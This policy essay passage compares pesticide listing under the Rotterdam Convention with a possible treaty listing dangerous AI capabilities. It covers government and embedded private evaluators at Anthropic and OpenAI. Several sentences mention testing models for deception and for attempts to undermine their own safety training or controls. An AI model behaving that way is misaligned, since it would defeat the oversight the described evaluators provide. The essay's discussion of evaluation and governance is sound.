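The Rotterdam secretariat offers guidance, examples of earlier notifications, standard forms and direct help filling them in. It can put a national authority in touch with outside experts. FAO runs an online toolkit for judging a pesticide's risk under local conditions. New members of the Rotterdam committee receive training, which several praised in 2025. However, the secretariat had received no money for interpretation at meetings or translation of the committee's handbook.

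There isn't much evidence that this help leads to listings. Mozambique is the best documented case. FAO's project helped the country identify and ban dangerous pesticides, which was its main purpose. It also produced nine notifications for the 2025 meeting, more than any other country sent. But the project had not collected evidence of exposure for each pesticide, and the committee accepted none of the nine. The project would probably have done better if it had started from the committee's criteria, at little extra cost, because the surveyors were already talking to the farmers.

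Chile had more success by using research done elsewhere. Its case against methomyl combined national poisoning data with a review by the EU's food safety agency, and most members thought this was good enough. This suggests that a country can use outside research if it has someone who can connect the findings to local conditions.

Poorer parties have also asked for changes to the Rotterdam Convention itself. In October 2016, fourteen African parties, including Mozambique, proposed amending its article on technical assistance, according to the convention's *Proposed amendments*.

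### Who can test AI models

Fewer governments could write a dossier on an advanced AI model than on a pesticide. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested several companies' models before release, under voluntary agreements. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models under the AI Act. China requires companies to assess chatbots before releasing them to the public, but mainly for the content of their answers. Kenya, Japan, Singapore and others belong to an international network of government testing bodies, but membership gives them no right to examine an unreleased model.

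Private evaluators have had more access than most governments. METR, an American nonprofit, studies what AI systems can do and whether they might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Evaluators with access to a model may still be unable to determine how capable it is. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities without more hard tasks. This matters less for proposing an AI capability listing than for enforcing one, because a proposer has to show only that some system has reached a dangerous level of skill, while a company that says its model falls below the threshold has to show that the tests did not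 underestimate the model's abilities.

Timing matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that problems like those behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught them. Apollo, which tests models for deception, therefore wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It has a stake in such arrangements, but its point about timing seems right.

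Anthropic moved in this direction on 15 October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions. The terms were stricter for an earlier project. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked almost entirely from one internal document, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it did not and redacted nothing.

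The first report from inside the company came three weeks after the announcement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, and Anthropic did not pay for it. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate.

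That comes to roughly half a year of one person's work, which many environment ministries could afford. They would find it much harder to gain access, or to hire people who know what to look for once they have it.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say which conclusions depended on redacted material. A treaty committee that received such a report would have a credible conclusion without most of the evidence behind it. The Rotterdam committee's treatment of Mozambique suggests how a committee might respond.

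OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own safety training or controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

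OpenAI's chief executive had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run it. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

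None of these assessors is looking specifically for skills that a treaty should list. Mozambique's survey illustrates the risk, because evidence collected for one purpose often lacks what another requires.

### Building capacity or widening the right

One reading of this record is that states mostly need help using the right to propose that they already have. The EU's quick repair of its dichlorvos notification shows what a well-staffed government can do with that right. AI might be an easier case than pesticides in one respect. A pesticide's danger depends on local crops, clothing and climate, whereas a model that can break into a hospital's computers in California can do the same in Maputo. An AI treaty would therefore have little reason to require evidence from each proposer's own territory, or matching reports from two regions. Any government could use the same good test report, and its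 officials would need to understand and defend the report but would not need to run a laboratory.

Evidence of actual harm would be harder for poorer governments to supply. Suppose attackers used AI to shut down a hospital in Laos. The government could describe the damage in detail and still not know which model the attackers had used, or whether a less capable one would have been enough. It had much the same problem with the farmers' unlabelled pesticide.

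Testing capacity also takes years to build, and AI companies compete for the same specialists. A ministry that trained three testers might lose two to an AI company. A shared regional testing centre could be more realistic than a separate institute in every country.

The other reading is that the right should go to whoever holds the evidence, though those who hold it may be unable or unwilling to propose anything. METR or Apollo could probably draft a strong proposal now, without first having to persuade a foreign ministry. But both work inside these companies by invitation. If either proposed restricting its host's most profitable model, it might not be invited back, and the host could redact the test results behind the proposal. Government testers who rely on voluntary agreements are only slightly better placed. Developers need no one's permission to use the same evidence, but they have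 commercial reasons to stay silent.

Both remedies therefore depend on a legal right of access to models and a way to show reviewers confidential evidence without publishing it. A treaty that provided these would make the right to propose less important for evaluators, because they could give a finished dossier to any willing government. Switzerland did something similar for New Zealand's work on the grey junglefowl. The remaining reason to give evaluators the right themselves is that every government might be unwilling to submit their dossier, which is more likely when it concerns a leading American or Chinese company.
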